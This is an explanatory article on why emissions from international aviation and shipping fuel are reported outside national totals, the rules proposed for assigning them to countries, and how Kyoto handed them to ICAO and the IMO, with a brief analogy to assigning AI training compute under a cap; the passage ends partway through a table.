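# International aviation and shipping fuel: emissions no country counts, and what they teach about counting AI training compute

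## What is bunker fuel, and how can emissions be reported but not counted?

Bunker fuel is fuel sold to ships or aircraft for international journeys. The name comes from the coal bunkers of steamships, and it now covers jet kerosene as well as the heavy fuel oil and gas oil that ships burn. Burning bunker fuel released about 1.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) in 2024, or 3.3% of the world's fossil CO2, according to the *2025 report* (2025) from EDGAR, an emissions database maintained by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A country with emissions of that size would rank fifth in the world, between Russia and Japan.

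Governments estimate and publish the emissions from bunker fuel sold on their own territory, but leave them out of the totals against which their climate targets are set. They do this under the rules of the UNFCCC, the 1992 UN climate convention under which governments later made the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

### The inventory, the total and the lines below it

Every year a country's statisticians report its greenhouse gas emissions to the UNFCCC in a national inventory. For each sector of the economy (power stations, road transport, cement works, farms and so on), they multiply a measure of activity by an emission factor, the quantity of gas that one unit of the activity releases. The sum over the sectors is the national total. If a government has promised to cut emissions by some percentage, other governments use this total to check whether it has.

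A country must estimate and report some emissions in its inventory without adding them to the national total. These are called memo items, and they include emissions from bunker fuel. The UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport* explains that because bunker fuel emissions are not in the national totals, industrialised countries' commitments under the convention and the Kyoto Protocol do not apply to them. The reporting guidelines for industrialised countries and the Paris Agreement's transparency rules also keep these emissions separate, so the practice has outlasted the treaty for which negotiators first debated it.

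Reporting bunker fuel separately from the national total weakens a government's incentive to reduce its use, because the reductions don't count towards the government's target. Suppose that fuel suppliers in a large port sell a million tonnes less fuel to ocean-going ships than the year before. The memo item falls by a little over three million tonnes of CO2, but the national total doesn't change. If filling stations in the same country sell a million tonnes less diesel to lorries, the national total falls by about three million tonnes.

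Negotiators did not intend to leave these emissions in a memo item permanently. They considered several ways of assigning the emissions to countries but agreed on none. The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to limit the emissions through two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO).

### What makes a journey international

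A single supplier may sell fuel to both a coastal ferry and a container ship bound for Asia, but only the ferry's fuel counts toward the national emissions total. Inventory compilers tell the two apart using guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2006), the body that assesses climate science for governments. A journey is domestic if it departs and arrives in the same country, and international if it departs from one country and arrives in another.

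No other factor affects whether a journey is domestic or international, including the ship's flag, the airline's nationality, the owner's address and the distance travelled. The IPCC's example of a domestic journey is San Francisco to Honolulu, which crosses nearly 4,000 kilometres of ocean. A short ferry crossing on a lake between two countries is international.

The test applies to each leg separately. If an aircraft flies from Chicago to New York, exchanges some of its passengers there and continues to London, the first leg is domestic and the second is international. The CO2 from the first leg goes into the national total of the United States, including the share of a passenger who stays aboard to London, and the CO2 from the second goes into the memo item. The exception is what the IPCC calls a technical stop, where the aircraft lands in New York only to refuel or to repair a fault,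 and nobody and nothing gets on or off. In that case, the IPCC allows the country to treat the whole trip from Chicago to London as international, provided it has explicit data.

Ships follow the same rule. A container ship registered in Panama and owned in Greece sails from Singapore to Rotterdam, unloads part of its cargo, moves along the coast to Amsterdam and then leaves for Hamburg. The leg between the two Dutch ports is domestic and the other two are international, regardless of where the ship is registered or owned.

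Earlier IPCC guidance asked compilers to find out whether passengers and freight had boarded or left at each intermediate stop within a country. Hardly any movement records show this, since most list only a departure and the next arrival, and experts from ICAO and the UNFCCC noted the difficulty at a 2004 meeting. The 2006 guidelines dropped the requirement. The IPCC thought the change was very unlikely to alter the estimates much, and it still lets countries use the older definitions if they explain why.

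All fuel supplied to commercial fishing boats in a country counts as domestic, wherever the boats fish. A trawler in the middle of the Atlantic therefore adds to the total of the country where it refuelled, while a freighter passing it on the way to another continent adds to no country's total. Governments can assign emissions on the high seas to a country, as they have done for fishing. Military fuel also counts as domestic if a government lacks the data to split it between domestic and international use. Fuel for multilateral operations under the UN Charter is a separate memo item.

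### From tonnes of fuel to tonnes of CO2

The basic estimate needs no knowledge of where any ship or aircraft went. The compiler finds out how much fuel suppliers in the country sold for international journeys and multiplies:

CO2 emitted = tonnes of fuel sold × about 3.15

The factor depends on the fuel's carbon content. Aviation and marine fuels are about 86% carbon by weight, and every 12 tonnes of carbon combine with oxygen from the air to make 44 tonnes of CO2, so burning one tonne of fuel produces 0.86 × 44/12, or roughly 3.15, tonnes of CO2. The UNFCCC's *Detailed Information on Electricity Trade and International Bunker Fuels* (1996), a paper the secretariat wrote for negotiators, lists factors of 3.155 for aviation fuel and 3.150 for marine fuel.

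In that paper the secretariat also worked out the emissions of the industrialised countries for 1992, from fuel deliveries recorded by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The Netherlands makes a good example because its bunker sales are so large for its size. Dividing the Dutch CO2 figures by the two factors recovers the fuel behind them, and the calculation then runs as follows:

- Aviation: 1.86 million tonnes of fuel × 3.155 = 5.9 million tonnes of CO2
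- Shipping: 10.51 million tonnes of fuel × 3.150 = 33.1 million tonnes of CO2
- Together: 39.0 million tonnes of CO2

EDGAR's country figures exclude bunker fuel, as national totals do, so they can be compared with the 39 million tonnes of Dutch bunker emissions in 1992. In EDGAR, Dutch emissions were 165 million tonnes of CO2 in 1990 and 177 million in 2000, so the 1992 bunker emissions were equal to between a fifth and a quarter of what the country counted as its own. By 2024 Dutch emissions had fallen to 119 million tonnes, 28% below 1990. The 1992 bunker emissions would equal a third of that total.

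Most of those emissions had little to do with Dutch consumption. Ships from all over the world refuel at Rotterdam. According to the secretariat's figures, the Netherlands supplied 12.3% of the world's marine fuel oil and 9.8% of its marine gas oil in 1993, ranking second in both markets. Adding the memo item to the national total would have made the country responsible for these emissions because ships found it convenient to refuel there.

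The IPCC puts the uncertainty in the emission factor at about 1.5% for diesel and 3% for residual fuel oil, the heavy grade that many large ships burn. The amount of fuel is less certain, especially the split between domestic and international sales. The IPCC puts this uncertainty at around 5% with complete surveys of shipping, but it can reach 50% with incomplete surveys or rough estimates. Compilers without a better source can use tax records, since most countries tax fuel for domestic journeys and exempt fuel for international ones. Misclassifying fuel matters more than an ordinary statistical error because it adds emissions to the national total or removes them from it.

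### How large the emissions are and how fast they have grown

The table compares bunker emissions with those of the Annex I countries, the industrialised countries listed in the UNFCCC. Only these countries had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol. The figures come from EDGAR and cover only fossil CO2. The Annex I row is the sum of EDGAR's country estimates, so it will differ somewhat from the totals the countries report.

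| | 1990, million tonnes | 2024, million tonnes | Change | Share of world, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International aviation | 261 | 614 | +136% | 1.55% |
| International shipping | 371 | 698 | +88% | 1.76% |
| Aviation and shipping together | 632 | 1,312 | +108% | 3.31% |
| Annex I countries, without bunker fuel | 14,843 | 12,071 | −19% | 30.5% |
| World | 22,660 | 39,633 | +75% | 100% |

Emissions from bunker fuel doubled while those of the countries with Kyoto targets fell by almost a fifth. This comparison is imperfect because about two fifths of the Annex I decline took place in Russia and Ukraine, whose industries collapsed after 1990, and because the bunker figures include fuel sold outside Annex I, in places such as Singapore and the Gulf. The world total is a fairer comparison, and bunker emissions grew faster than that too, rising from 2.8% to 3.3% of it. We can't tell from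 these figures how much of the growth came from the missing targets and how much from the expansion of trade and travel.

Aviation emissions were 536 million tonnes in 2015 and 296 million in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. By 2024 they had passed the 2015 level. Shipping emissions were only slightly lower in 2020 than in 2015, at 636 million tonnes compared with 660 million.

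Later figures are projections. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists who publish a yearly carbon budget, expected emissions from international aviation to rise 6.8% in 2025, to above their pre-pandemic level, and those from international shipping to stay flat. In November 2026, the group's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projected a 1% fall for each that year. Applying those rates to EDGAR's 2024 figures gives about 650 million tonnes for aviation and 690 million for shipping in 2026. These estimates are rough because they combine two datasets.

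The small decline has much to do with war. The Global Carbon Project attributes part of aviation's fall to reduced activity in the Middle East. Climate TRACE (2026), a group that tracks emissions source by source, found that shipping emissions fell in the first half of the year and thinks the closure of the Strait of Hormuz is the likely reason.

### Why fuel sales and movements give different answers

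Analysts can estimate emissions from ships and aircraft by adding up fuel sales, or by tracking journeys and calculating how much fuel they used. The two methods should give the same total for the world, but they can give different totals for a single country because a ship may burn fuel far from where it bought it. The UNFCCC secretariat noted in 1996 that fuel can make up more than half of a ship's operating costs. Prices differ between ports, so operators refuel wherever it suits their schedule and budget. Aircraft on long routes usually take only enough fuel to reach the next airport, because extra fuel adds weight, but on short routes they may carry enough for several stops.

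The container ship from Singapore shows how this can make the test for international journeys fail. Its leg from Rotterdam to Amsterdam is domestic, so its emissions should count in the Dutch total. But if the ship filled its tanks in Singapore, the fuel is missing from Dutch sales records and Singapore's figures include it as fuel for an international voyage. A compiler who works from sales will miss the domestic leg.

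Sales statistics also have gaps, which do not cancel out in the world total. The secretariat found that UN statistics for 1990 showed nearly 100 million tonnes of marine bunker sales, but China and Russia were among the countries missing. Sources that covered all countries suggested 150 million tonnes. At 3.15 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of fuel, these figures imply about 315 and 470 million tonnes of CO2. EDGAR's present figure for 1990 is between them, at 371 million.

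The gap was wider for aviation. The secretariat's paper gives 138 million tonnes of fuel for international flights around the same date. Burning that much fuel emits 435 million tonnes of CO2, two thirds more than the 261 million in EDGAR for 1990. The higher figure probably includes domestic flights. A table in the same paper lists the fuel that airlines took on in 1993 in eighteen countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany, and the total is only 53 million tonnes. Other countries seem unlikely to have supplied the remaining 85 million tonnes of international fuel.

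National reports from that period were no more consistent. For 1990, only seven industrialised countries gave a separate figure for aviation. France reported 8.6 million tonnes of CO2 from all its bunker fuel in 1990, while the secretariat, using IEA data, calculated 17.9 million for 1992, although French traffic did not double in those two years. Australia's two figures, 6.3 and 6.4 million tonnes, nearly match, so the discrepancies came mainly from how particular countries classified their fuel rather than from the arithmetic.

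Estimating fuel use from the movements of ships and aircraft introduces different errors. For aircraft, an analyst takes the departure airport, the destination and the aircraft type, and looks up how much fuel such a flight normally uses. ICAO made the 1993 estimates in roughly this way, from scheduled flight times and manufacturers' data. The calculation left out unscheduled flights, counted some flights twice and assumed that no aircraft circled before landing. It gave 2.07 million tonnes of fuel for the Netherlands, compared with the 1.86 million implied by deliveries in 1992. A year's growth may explain some of the difference.

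For ships, the result depends heavily on speed. Fuel use rises with roughly the cube of speed, so a ship that goes 25% faster burns about twice as much. In 2006 the IPCC ranked ship movement data near the bottom of its list of sources and national energy statistics at the top. For aviation, however, it considered flight movements the more accurate basis for separating domestic from international fuel.

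Ship tracking has improved a great deal since. Large ships now broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio, and satellites pick up the signals in mid-ocean. The IMO's Fourth Greenhouse Gas Study, published in 2020, combined these tracks with engine data to estimate each ship's fuel use hour by hour. It estimated that all shipping, including domestic shipping and fishing, emitted 1,056 million tonnes of CO2 in 2018. The study gave two figures for the international share, based on different definitions of international shipping.

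The voyage-based total was 740 million tonnes. It follows the IPCC's test and counts emissions from voyages between ports in different countries. The vessel-based total was 919 million tonnes. For this total, the analysts sorted ships by type and size and counted all emissions from the kinds that usually cross oceans as international, including those from trips between two ports in the same country. Both totals are based on the same ships, fuel and year, so the difference of 179 million tonnes, more than the Netherlands emitted in 2015, comes from the definition alone. The definition also changes the growth in international shipping emissions from 2012 to 2018, which was 5.6% on the voyage basis and 8.4% on the vessel basis.

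EDGAR's shipping figures, which are based on IEA fuel statistics, are lower than both totals, at 660 million tonnes for 2015 and 636 million for 2020. They are 11% to 14% below the voyage-based total, which uses the same definition of international, though the years do not match exactly. Some fuel burned on international voyages evidently never appears in the statistics as bunker fuel. It may be missing altogether or included in some country's domestic figures.

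### The same question for AI training

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. Its training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A training-compute cap is an agreed limit on that number, either for each run or for all of a country's runs in a given period. A company in one country can direct a run on chips it rents in a second country, in a data centre owned by a firm from a third. Even a perfect count of the FLOP would not settle which country's allowance the run counts against or, if the cap applies to each run, which government has to enforce it.

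## To which country could the emissions have been assigned?

In June 1996 the UNFCCC secretariat described eight ways of treating bunker fuel emissions, at the request of the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), the convention's standing technical committee. One leaves the emissions in the memo item. The other seven are assignment rules, each determining which country must add an emission to its national total.

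Different rules would assign the emissions from the same voyage to different countries. In a hypothetical case, a bulk carrier buys 1,000 tonnes of fuel in Singapore and burns it on a later voyage from Brazil to China, releasing 3,150 tonnes of CO2. A Greek company owns the ship and has registered it in Panama, a Danish firm operates it, and a trader in Switzerland owns the cargo.

| Assignment rule | Country charged | Tonnes of CO2 | Annex I country? |
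|---|---|---|---|
| No assignment | None (Singapore reports a memo item) | 0 | – |
| In proportion to national emissions | Every country | About 990 to Annex I countries, 2,160 to the others | Some |
| Where the fuel is sold | Singapore | 3,150 | No |
| Carrier: nationality of the company | Greece | 3,150 | Yes |
| Carrier: registration of the ship | Panama | 3,150 | No |
| Carrier: country of the operator | Denmark | 3,150 | Yes |
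| Ship's departure or destination | Brazil or China, or both | 3,150, or 1,575 each | No |
| Cargo's departure or destination | Brazil or China, or both | 3,150, or 1,575 each | No |
| Cargo owner's country | Switzerland | 3,150 | Yes |
| National space where the fuel burns | Brazil and China | 63 each, and 3,024 to no country | No |

The proportional row uses EDGAR's emissions for 2024. The last row assumes that the ship burns 20 tonnes of fuel in Brazilian waters, 20 in Chinese waters and the rest on the high seas.

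Depending on the rule, any of seven countries could have been assigned all of the voyage's emissions. Only Greece, Denmark and Switzerland are Annex I countries, so assigning the emissions to one of the other four would have added them to a national total that no Kyoto target limited.

### Questions for judging a rule

The UNFCCC's *Methodological issues* (1996), a companion to the note that describes the eight options, contains the questions that the secretariat considered relevant to the choice. The main ones are:

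- Can the country control the emissions charged to it?
- Can statisticians produce the necessary data with enough precision?
- Does the polluter pay?
- Is the rule equitable?
- Does it cover all international emissions?

The secretariat also asked whether a rule would suit gases other than CO2, whether it should apply to both ships and aircraft, and whether it would help governments project future emissions.

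The European Commission later drew up a similar list, which appears in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's 2003 review, *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options*. The Commission added that a good rule should rely on existing data as far as possible and should not give companies a reason to refuel or register elsewhere to move the charge. It also admitted that the polluter is hard to identify. On the voyage from Brazil, it could be the Swiss trader who wants the goods moved, the shipping company that moves them or the supplier in Singapore that sold the fuel.

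### No assignment, or a share for every country

Leaving the emissions unassigned requires the least data, because a world total is enough to set an international limit. It adds nothing to any country's total and gives no government a new reason to act. But the UNFCCC secretariat noted that governments would still have to decide who was ultimately responsible, since ICAO and the IMO are not parties to the convention.

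Unassigned emissions also lead to double counting if carriers can trade permits with other industries. If a German power station cuts its emissions by a million tonnes and sells the permits to an airline, the airline uses them to cover a million tonnes of its own emissions, while Germany's national total falls by the same million. Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution raised this problem in 2002, and the Danish Environmental Protection Agency concluded from it that aviation may eventually have to enter the national inventories even if ICAO regulates it.

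Dividing the emissions among countries in proportion to their national emissions is almost as simple. By the secretariat's estimates for 1990, each country would have added about 2% to its total for shipping and another 2% for aviation. A carrier can't keep its emissions from being counted by changing its port, flag or route, because the shares don't depend on any of them. The secretariat thought the rule might encourage international measures, since every country would be responsible for some of the emissions.

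However, this method gives a single government very little reason to act alone. The Netherlands produces about 0.3% of the world's CO2, excluding bunker fuel. If the Dutch government cut bunker emissions by a million tonnes, the emissions assigned to the Netherlands would fall by only about 3,000 tonnes, and the rest of the reduction would go to other countries.

The rule also takes no account of who flies and ships. Landlocked countries would be assigned shipping emissions in the same proportion as port countries. Countries that burn a lot of coal for electricity would be assigned a large share of aviation's emissions, while France, Sweden and Switzerland, which rely on hydroelectric and nuclear power, would be assigned a small one. The Danish review therefore concluded that the rule fails the polluter-pays test.

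### The country that sells the fuel

Assigning emissions to the country where the fuel is sold would need no new statistics, because governments already collect fuel sales data for the memo item. It would also remove the split between domestic and international fuel, since both would go into the same total. Road transport already works this way. If a lorry fills up in Luxembourg and drives to Spain, Luxembourg counts the emissions.

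For shipping, the rule gives the country that sells the fuel little real control. The government can tax the fuel or limit its sale, but a ship with large tanks can buy elsewhere. If a country charges $100 for each tonne of CO2 from fuel sold in its ports, each tonne of fuel costs $315 more. A ship that needs 1,000 tonnes saves $315,000 by filling up in a country without the charge. Its route and emissions stay the same, but the emissions count toward another country's total.

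Tankering is carrying more fuel than the next leg needs, to avoid buying it at the next stop. Airlines mostly do it on short routes. An aircraft burns more when it carries extra fuel, so tankering in response to a charge can raise total emissions.

Control also depends on which countries take part. *Allocation and control of emissions from bunker fuels* (1994), prepared for the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, which negotiated the convention, warned that ships could buy their fuel in countries without commitments instead, and emissions would not fall. In *Aviation and maritime transport in a post 2012 climate policy regime*, Faber, Boon and colleagues (2006) considered an internationally coordinated fuel tax nearly impossible because governments guard their power to tax. If each government set its own rate, ships would refuel where the rate was lowest.

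Assigning emissions to the country where the fuel is sold would weigh most on countries with busy ports and airports. According to the 1994 paper, bunker fuel would have added more than 50% to the fuel emissions of some small countries with major harbours and airports. Many of the passengers and goods carried using that fuel only change planes or ships there.

### The carrier's country

A country could instead count the emissions of its own carriers, wherever they travel. The secretariat offered three versions of this rule, based on the nationality of the transporting company, the country where the ship or aircraft is registered, and the country of the operator. A shipping company may belong to companies in several other countries, hire a management firm abroad to run its ships, and use an agency in another country to crew them.

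Data could be obtained for two of these versions. Airlines record how much fuel they take on, and a government could require shipping companies based in the country to report the same. For registered ships, the secretariat suggested using the oil record book, a log required under MARPOL, the IMO's convention on pollution from ships. The secretariat considered the operator a poor choice for shipping because operators are far removed from the data and from the main decisions on maintenance and finance.

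A government can tax or set standards for companies based in its territory, which can affect fuel use worldwide. The secretariat thought that in shipping, only the company's home country had this kind of influence. The countries where ships are registered collect fees but often have little to do with how the ships are run.

The choice of version would have shifted large quantities of emissions between countries. This table shows the secretariat's figures for the world cargo fleet, measured by carrying capacity (deadweight tonnage), and for sales of marine fuel oil. A dash means the country is not among the leading countries in that list.

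| | Share of fleet by registration, 1995 | Share of fleet by ownership, 1992 | Share of fuel oil sales, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 15.0% | – | – |
| Liberia | 13.5% | – | – |
| Greece | 7.2% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Norway | 4.2% | 7.9% | – |
| Japan | 3.9% | 13.3% | 7.9% |
| Singapore | 2.9% | 1.3% | 10.4% |
| United States | 2.3% | 8.7% | 21.0% |
| Netherlands | – | – | 12.3% |

More than a quarter of the fleet was registered in Panama and Liberia, but neither was among the leading ship-owning or fuel-selling countries. The United States sold a fifth of the fuel oil but had just over 2% of the fleet on its register.

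If EDGAR's 371 million tonnes for international shipping in 1990 were divided in proportion to tonnage, Greece would be assigned roughly 55 million tonnes based on ship ownership or 27 million based on registration. Marine fuel sold in Greece in 1992 produced only 8 million tonnes. Greece's domestic emissions were about 85 million tonnes that year, so the choice of rule could have raised the national total by anything from a tenth to two thirds.

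The secretariat doubted that the larger figures would be fair. Greek and Norwegian ships mostly carry goods between other countries and rarely call at home, while Japan, the United States and Britain move much of their trade in foreign ships. Assigning emissions to the carrier's country would ignore importers and exporters.

Aviation shows the same kind of gap on a smaller scale. In 1993 airlines took on 1.38 million tonnes of fuel in the United Arab Emirates, but the country's own airlines took on only 0.30 million. Russian airlines took on 3.30 million tonnes, nearly twice the 1.72 million that all airlines took on in Russia.

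#### Changing flag

Many owners register their ships in a country they have no other connection to, because its fees and taxes are low or its rules are light. Such registrations, called flags of convenience, are why Panama and Liberia have large fleets.

A climate charge based on registration would give shipowners another reason to look for a different register. If Panama made the Greek owner in the example pay for 3,150 tonnes, the owner could move the ship to the Liberian register and keep the same crew, cargo and route. The ship would fly a different flag, and its emissions would be counted in Liberia's inventory instead of Panama's. In 1994, the secretariat of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee told the committee that registrations are easily changed, and that a country wanting to discuss controls might not even find a real partner to discuss them with.

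Assigning emissions by the company's nationality slows avoidance but doesn't end it. According to Faber and colleagues, a company could move to a country without a target, or stay where it is and lose business to competitors based in such a country. In both cases the original country's total falls while the same goods travel the same distance. Airlines have stronger national ties than shipping companies, but mergers, leasing and privatisation weaken those ties.

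### The two ends of the journey

Emissions could be assigned to the country where a ship or aircraft departs or arrives, or split between the two. These places are harder to change. In 1996 the secretariat called this rule less practical. Countries would have had to exchange information on every voyage, ships with many short stops would have complicated the calculations, and there was no agreed method that accounted for a ship's speed. Satellite tracking has since removed much of this difficulty. Even in 2006, Faber and colleagues rated the data as good for both sectors, although some ship operators would have had to start recording their fuel use for each trip.

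The secretariat saw little room for a country to affect ships' emissions through national policy, but Faber and colleagues argued that a government can set conditions for any vessel that enters its ports, whatever its flag. It can require a certain efficiency, charge for emissions or demand permits. If the same conditions apply to all carriers on a route, a company gains nothing by changing its nationality. The European Union later based its own measures on departures and arrivals.

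A carrier can still avoid part of the charge by adding a stop. If a rule assigned each leg to the country of arrival, the ship from Brazil could call at a port in Vietnam before going on to China. The rule would then assign Vietnam the emissions from the long ocean crossing and China only those from the last few days. Unlike a change of flag, the detour adds time, fuel and port fees to every voyage, so it saves money only if the charge is high.

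Tying the charge to the cargo would defeat this manoeuvre. The goods still end up in China however many stops they make, and a container that changes ships at Rotterdam on its way to Poland counts for Poland rather than the Netherlands. But the rule needs far more data, to divide a ship's fuel among thousands of containers or a passenger aircraft's fuel between passengers and freight. Airlines that sell seats on each other's flights keep the details confidential.

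Faber and colleagues thought cargo data might become workable for shipping if electronic bills of lading, which record a shipment and its destination, became standard. The 1994 paper had raised two other problems. The final destination is not always clear, because sea freight bound for a landlocked country lands in another country first, and a government that wants to act on cargo has fewer tools than one that can regulate the vessel. A tax on transporting imports, for example, has to respect trade agreements.

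Both rules raise a question of fairness. A tropical resort country would be assigned part of the emissions from the flights that bring its visitors, even if nearly all of them come from Europe or North America. Faber and colleagues nevertheless considered the vessel's route the fairest basis for targets that differ between rich and poor countries. They reasoned that a country benefits from the people and goods that travel to and from it, and much less from the carrier's nationality. Poor countries could therefore have looser targets for their routes and let traffic grow.

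### Owners of the cargo, and national space

According to the Danish review, assigning emissions to the cargo owner's country, or for flights to the passenger's country of origin, comes closest to the polluter-pays principle. A German tourist's flight to Thailand would count toward Germany's emissions, and a transfer passenger's flights would no longer count toward those of the country with the hub airport.

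The data hardly exist. Airlines may know where their passengers come from, but they rarely publish it. Cargo can change hands at sea. If the Swiss trader sold the shipment to a Chinese buyer halfway across the ocean, someone would have to decide whether to assign the emissions to Switzerland, China or both. A trader who wanted to keep the emissions from counting toward a national target could hold the cargo through a subsidiary in a country without one. The Swiss government can tax the trader, but it does not control the ship's speed, engine or fuel.

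Assigning emissions to the country in whose territory they occur would be more consistent with how inventories treat cement works and power stations. Governments also have authority over their own waters and airspace. But ships and aircraft burn much of their fuel on or over the high seas, which belong to no country, so 96% of the emissions from the example voyage would remain unassigned. Measuring the rest would require matching each vessel's fuel use to its track, and carriers could reduce the charge by routing around a country.

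### How the rules compare for aviation

CE Delft's *National allocation of international aviation and marine CO2-emissions* presents a study, commissioned by the Dutch Civil Aviation Authority, of what each rule would mean for individual countries. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency reprinted its aviation results, which come from a computer model of air traffic in 1992. The table shows a selection of these results, with the aviation CO2 assigned to each country given as a percentage of the CO2 it emitted at home. The table omits the proportional rule because it gives every country 1.14%.

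| | Fuel sale | Airline's nationality | Aircraft's route | Passenger's route | Passenger's or cargo owner's country | National airspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 7.80 | 10.01 | 7.85 | 7.89 | 5.84 | 2.77 |
| Luxembourg | 3.68 | 0.57 | 3.32 | 4.58 | 1.14 | 0.37 |
| Netherlands | 3.13 | 4.39 | 3.13 | 3.52 | 1.96 | 0.55 |
| Australia | 2.85 | 2.28 | 2.86 | 1.97 | 1.17 | 1.39 |
| United Kingdom | 2.84 | 3.51 | 2.83 | 3.05 | 1.86 | 0.64 |
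| Japan | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.63 | 1.56 | 3.29 | 0.23 |
| Canada | 1.31 | 1.65 | 1.32 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 2.11 |
| United States | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.26 | 0.23 |
| World | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0.52 |

The Danish review found that assigning emissions by fuel sale, aircraft route or passenger route gives similar results for most countries. The results for fuel sale and aircraft route are almost identical, as expected if aircraft usually refuel before each departure. The model may assume that they do, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about tankering. For a few countries, the passenger route results differ more from the other two. Australia's share falls by almost a third, probably because its travellers often change planes on the way.

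For aviation, the choice among these three rules would have only slightly changed how emissions were divided among countries. It would mainly have determined which data governments had to collect and which loopholes they had to close. Assigning emissions by the airline's nationality would have made a larger difference. The Netherlands would have been assigned about 7.4 million tonnes instead of 5.2 million, because its airlines carry many people between other countries.

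The figures for the passenger's or cargo owner's country are weaker evidence. Nobody had worldwide data on the nationality of passengers and cargo owners, so the study divided the emissions by gross domestic product (GDP) instead. Japan's high figure therefore reflects the size of its economy, not the number of Japanese travellers. The countries outside the study's 23 countries and groupings are mostly developing countries, and they receive 18% of the emissions when these are divided by GDP, compared with 36% when they are assigned by fuel sale.

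Assigning emissions by national airspace would have covered only 0.52 of the 1.14 percentage points, so more than half of the emissions from international flights would have belonged to no country. Canada's share rises under this rule, presumably because many flights between the United States and other continents cross its territory.

The similarity between the three columns can't be assumed for shipping. A ship can sail for weeks on fuel from a port unrelated to its cargo or its next destination, as in the voyage from Brazil. The European Commission took account of this difference in 2002, when the Danish government surveyed opinion within the EU. The Commission's first preference was to assign aviation emissions by fuel sale and shipping emissions by the vessel's route.

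### The shortlist of December 1996

SBSTA took up the eight options in Geneva in December 1996. The United States and New Zealand wanted a shorter list, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks. The committee kept five options as the basis for further work:

- no assignment
- the country where the fuel is sold
- the carrier's nationality, registration or operator
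- the vessel's departure or destination
- the cargo's or passenger's departure or destination

The UNFCCC's scientific advisory body dropped three options: the proportional rule, assignment to the country of the cargo's owner or the passenger, and assignment by national space. Its *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice* (1997) records the decision without giving reasons. The secretariat's notes contain likely reasons for two of the three. The secretariat had found no way to get data on cargo owners and passengers, and it had called national space unfeasible because so many emissions occur outside it.

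It is harder to explain why the proportional rule was dropped. The secretariat had not marked it as impractical, but it had marked both departure-and-destination rules that way, and they survived. A plausible reason is that the proportional rule does poorly on the polluter-pays test, since it assigns countries emissions from traffic they have nothing to do with.

SBSTA would also have had to decide when a rule took effect. The Kyoto targets, agreed a year later, measured most countries' emissions against 1990. Adding bunker fuel only to later years would have made every target harder to meet, while adding it to 1990 as well would have favoured countries whose traffic had grown slowly since then. The secretariat had warned that such a correction could determine whether a country met its goal.

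Later researchers have disagreed about which rule is best. Faber and colleagues preferred to assign emissions by the vessel's route, chiefly because this leaves companies less room for evasion. In *Mitigation of CO2 emissions from international shipping through national allocation*, Selin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) preferred to assign them to the ship owner's country, under the UNFCCC, because this best met their criteria of effectiveness and equity. They compared five rules for shipping and found that ten countries would receive a clear majority of the emissions under each, though the ten would differ between rules. The emissions some governments were responsible for could grow a thousandfold or more.

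The disagreement depends partly on how much targets differ between countries. A shipping company saves money by relocating only if the new country charges less for emissions. If all the major shipowning countries had comparable limits, the main objection to assigning emissions to the owner's country would be much weaker. As long as some have strict limits and others have none, a rule based on ports is harder to escape, because cargo bound for China has to be unloaded somewhere near its buyer.

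## Why were the emissions left out and handed to ICAO and the IMO?

SBSTA never chose one of its five options. In December 1997, a year after it drew up the shortlist, governments meeting in Kyoto set binding targets for the industrialised countries. They left bunker fuel emissions out of the targets and told those countries to limit them through ICAO and the IMO. One reason was that governments had not agreed on a rule for assigning the emissions to countries, but some also preferred to have no such rule.

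### From a statistical habit to a treaty

The memo item started as a convention among energy statisticians. UN energy statistics already listed fuel for international ships and aircraft separately from national consumption, and the IPCC did the same in its first inventory instructions. The IPCC meant this to be temporary. In January 1994 the secretariat of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee explained that the IPCC expected governments to agree later on how to assign the emissions. The IEA and the EU's statistical office, however, listed only ships' fuel separately and included fuel for international flights in the national accounts.

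The secretariat gave the committee six options at that stage, including the memo item, and warned that many of the difficulties were political and economic rather than methodological. It also suggested that the committee could postpone the choice by accepting the IPCC's instructions provisionally and leaving the rest to the Conference of the Parties (COP), the regular meeting of the convention's member governments. According to a later United Nations note, the committee recommended that the COP take up the question.

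Governments had partly settled on delegating the emissions to ICAO and the IMO before they reached Kyoto. In 1995 the first COP, in Berlin, invited the two bodies to help SBSTA with both assigning and controlling the emissions (decision 4/CP.1), and SBSTA then asked for the paper that set out the eight options. The UNFCCC's *Chronological development under the SBSTA* records that when SBSTA drew up its shortlist in December 1996, it also noted that governments could work through ICAO and the IMO to control the emissions. By August 1997 SBSTA was calling on governments to do so.

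Countries had not settled whether to tax aviation fuel. A draft that the UNFCCC circulated before the conference called on industrialised countries to limit the emissions through ICAO and the IMO and "in particular work towards introducing aviation fuel taxation". The EU supported a tax. New Zealand also wanted countries to work through the two agencies, but its proposal did not include a tax. During the conference, the passage disappeared from one draft and returned in a later one as part of a compromise. It was now a separate paragraph with the binding word "shall", but it no longer mentioned a tax. The compromise also included a sentence from Switzerland that kept the question of how to assign the emissions on SBSTA's agenda.

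### What Article 2.2 requires

The paragraph became Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol, a single sentence. It says Annex I countries "shall pursue limitation or reduction of emissions" from aviation and marine bunker fuels, working through ICAO and the IMO respectively. It covers greenhouse gases not controlled by the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer. The full text is in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on Its Third Session* (1998), and a comparison with the national targets in Article 3 shows what Article 2.2 leaves out.

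| | National targets (Article 3) | Bunker fuel (Article 2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a duty | Annex I | Annex I |
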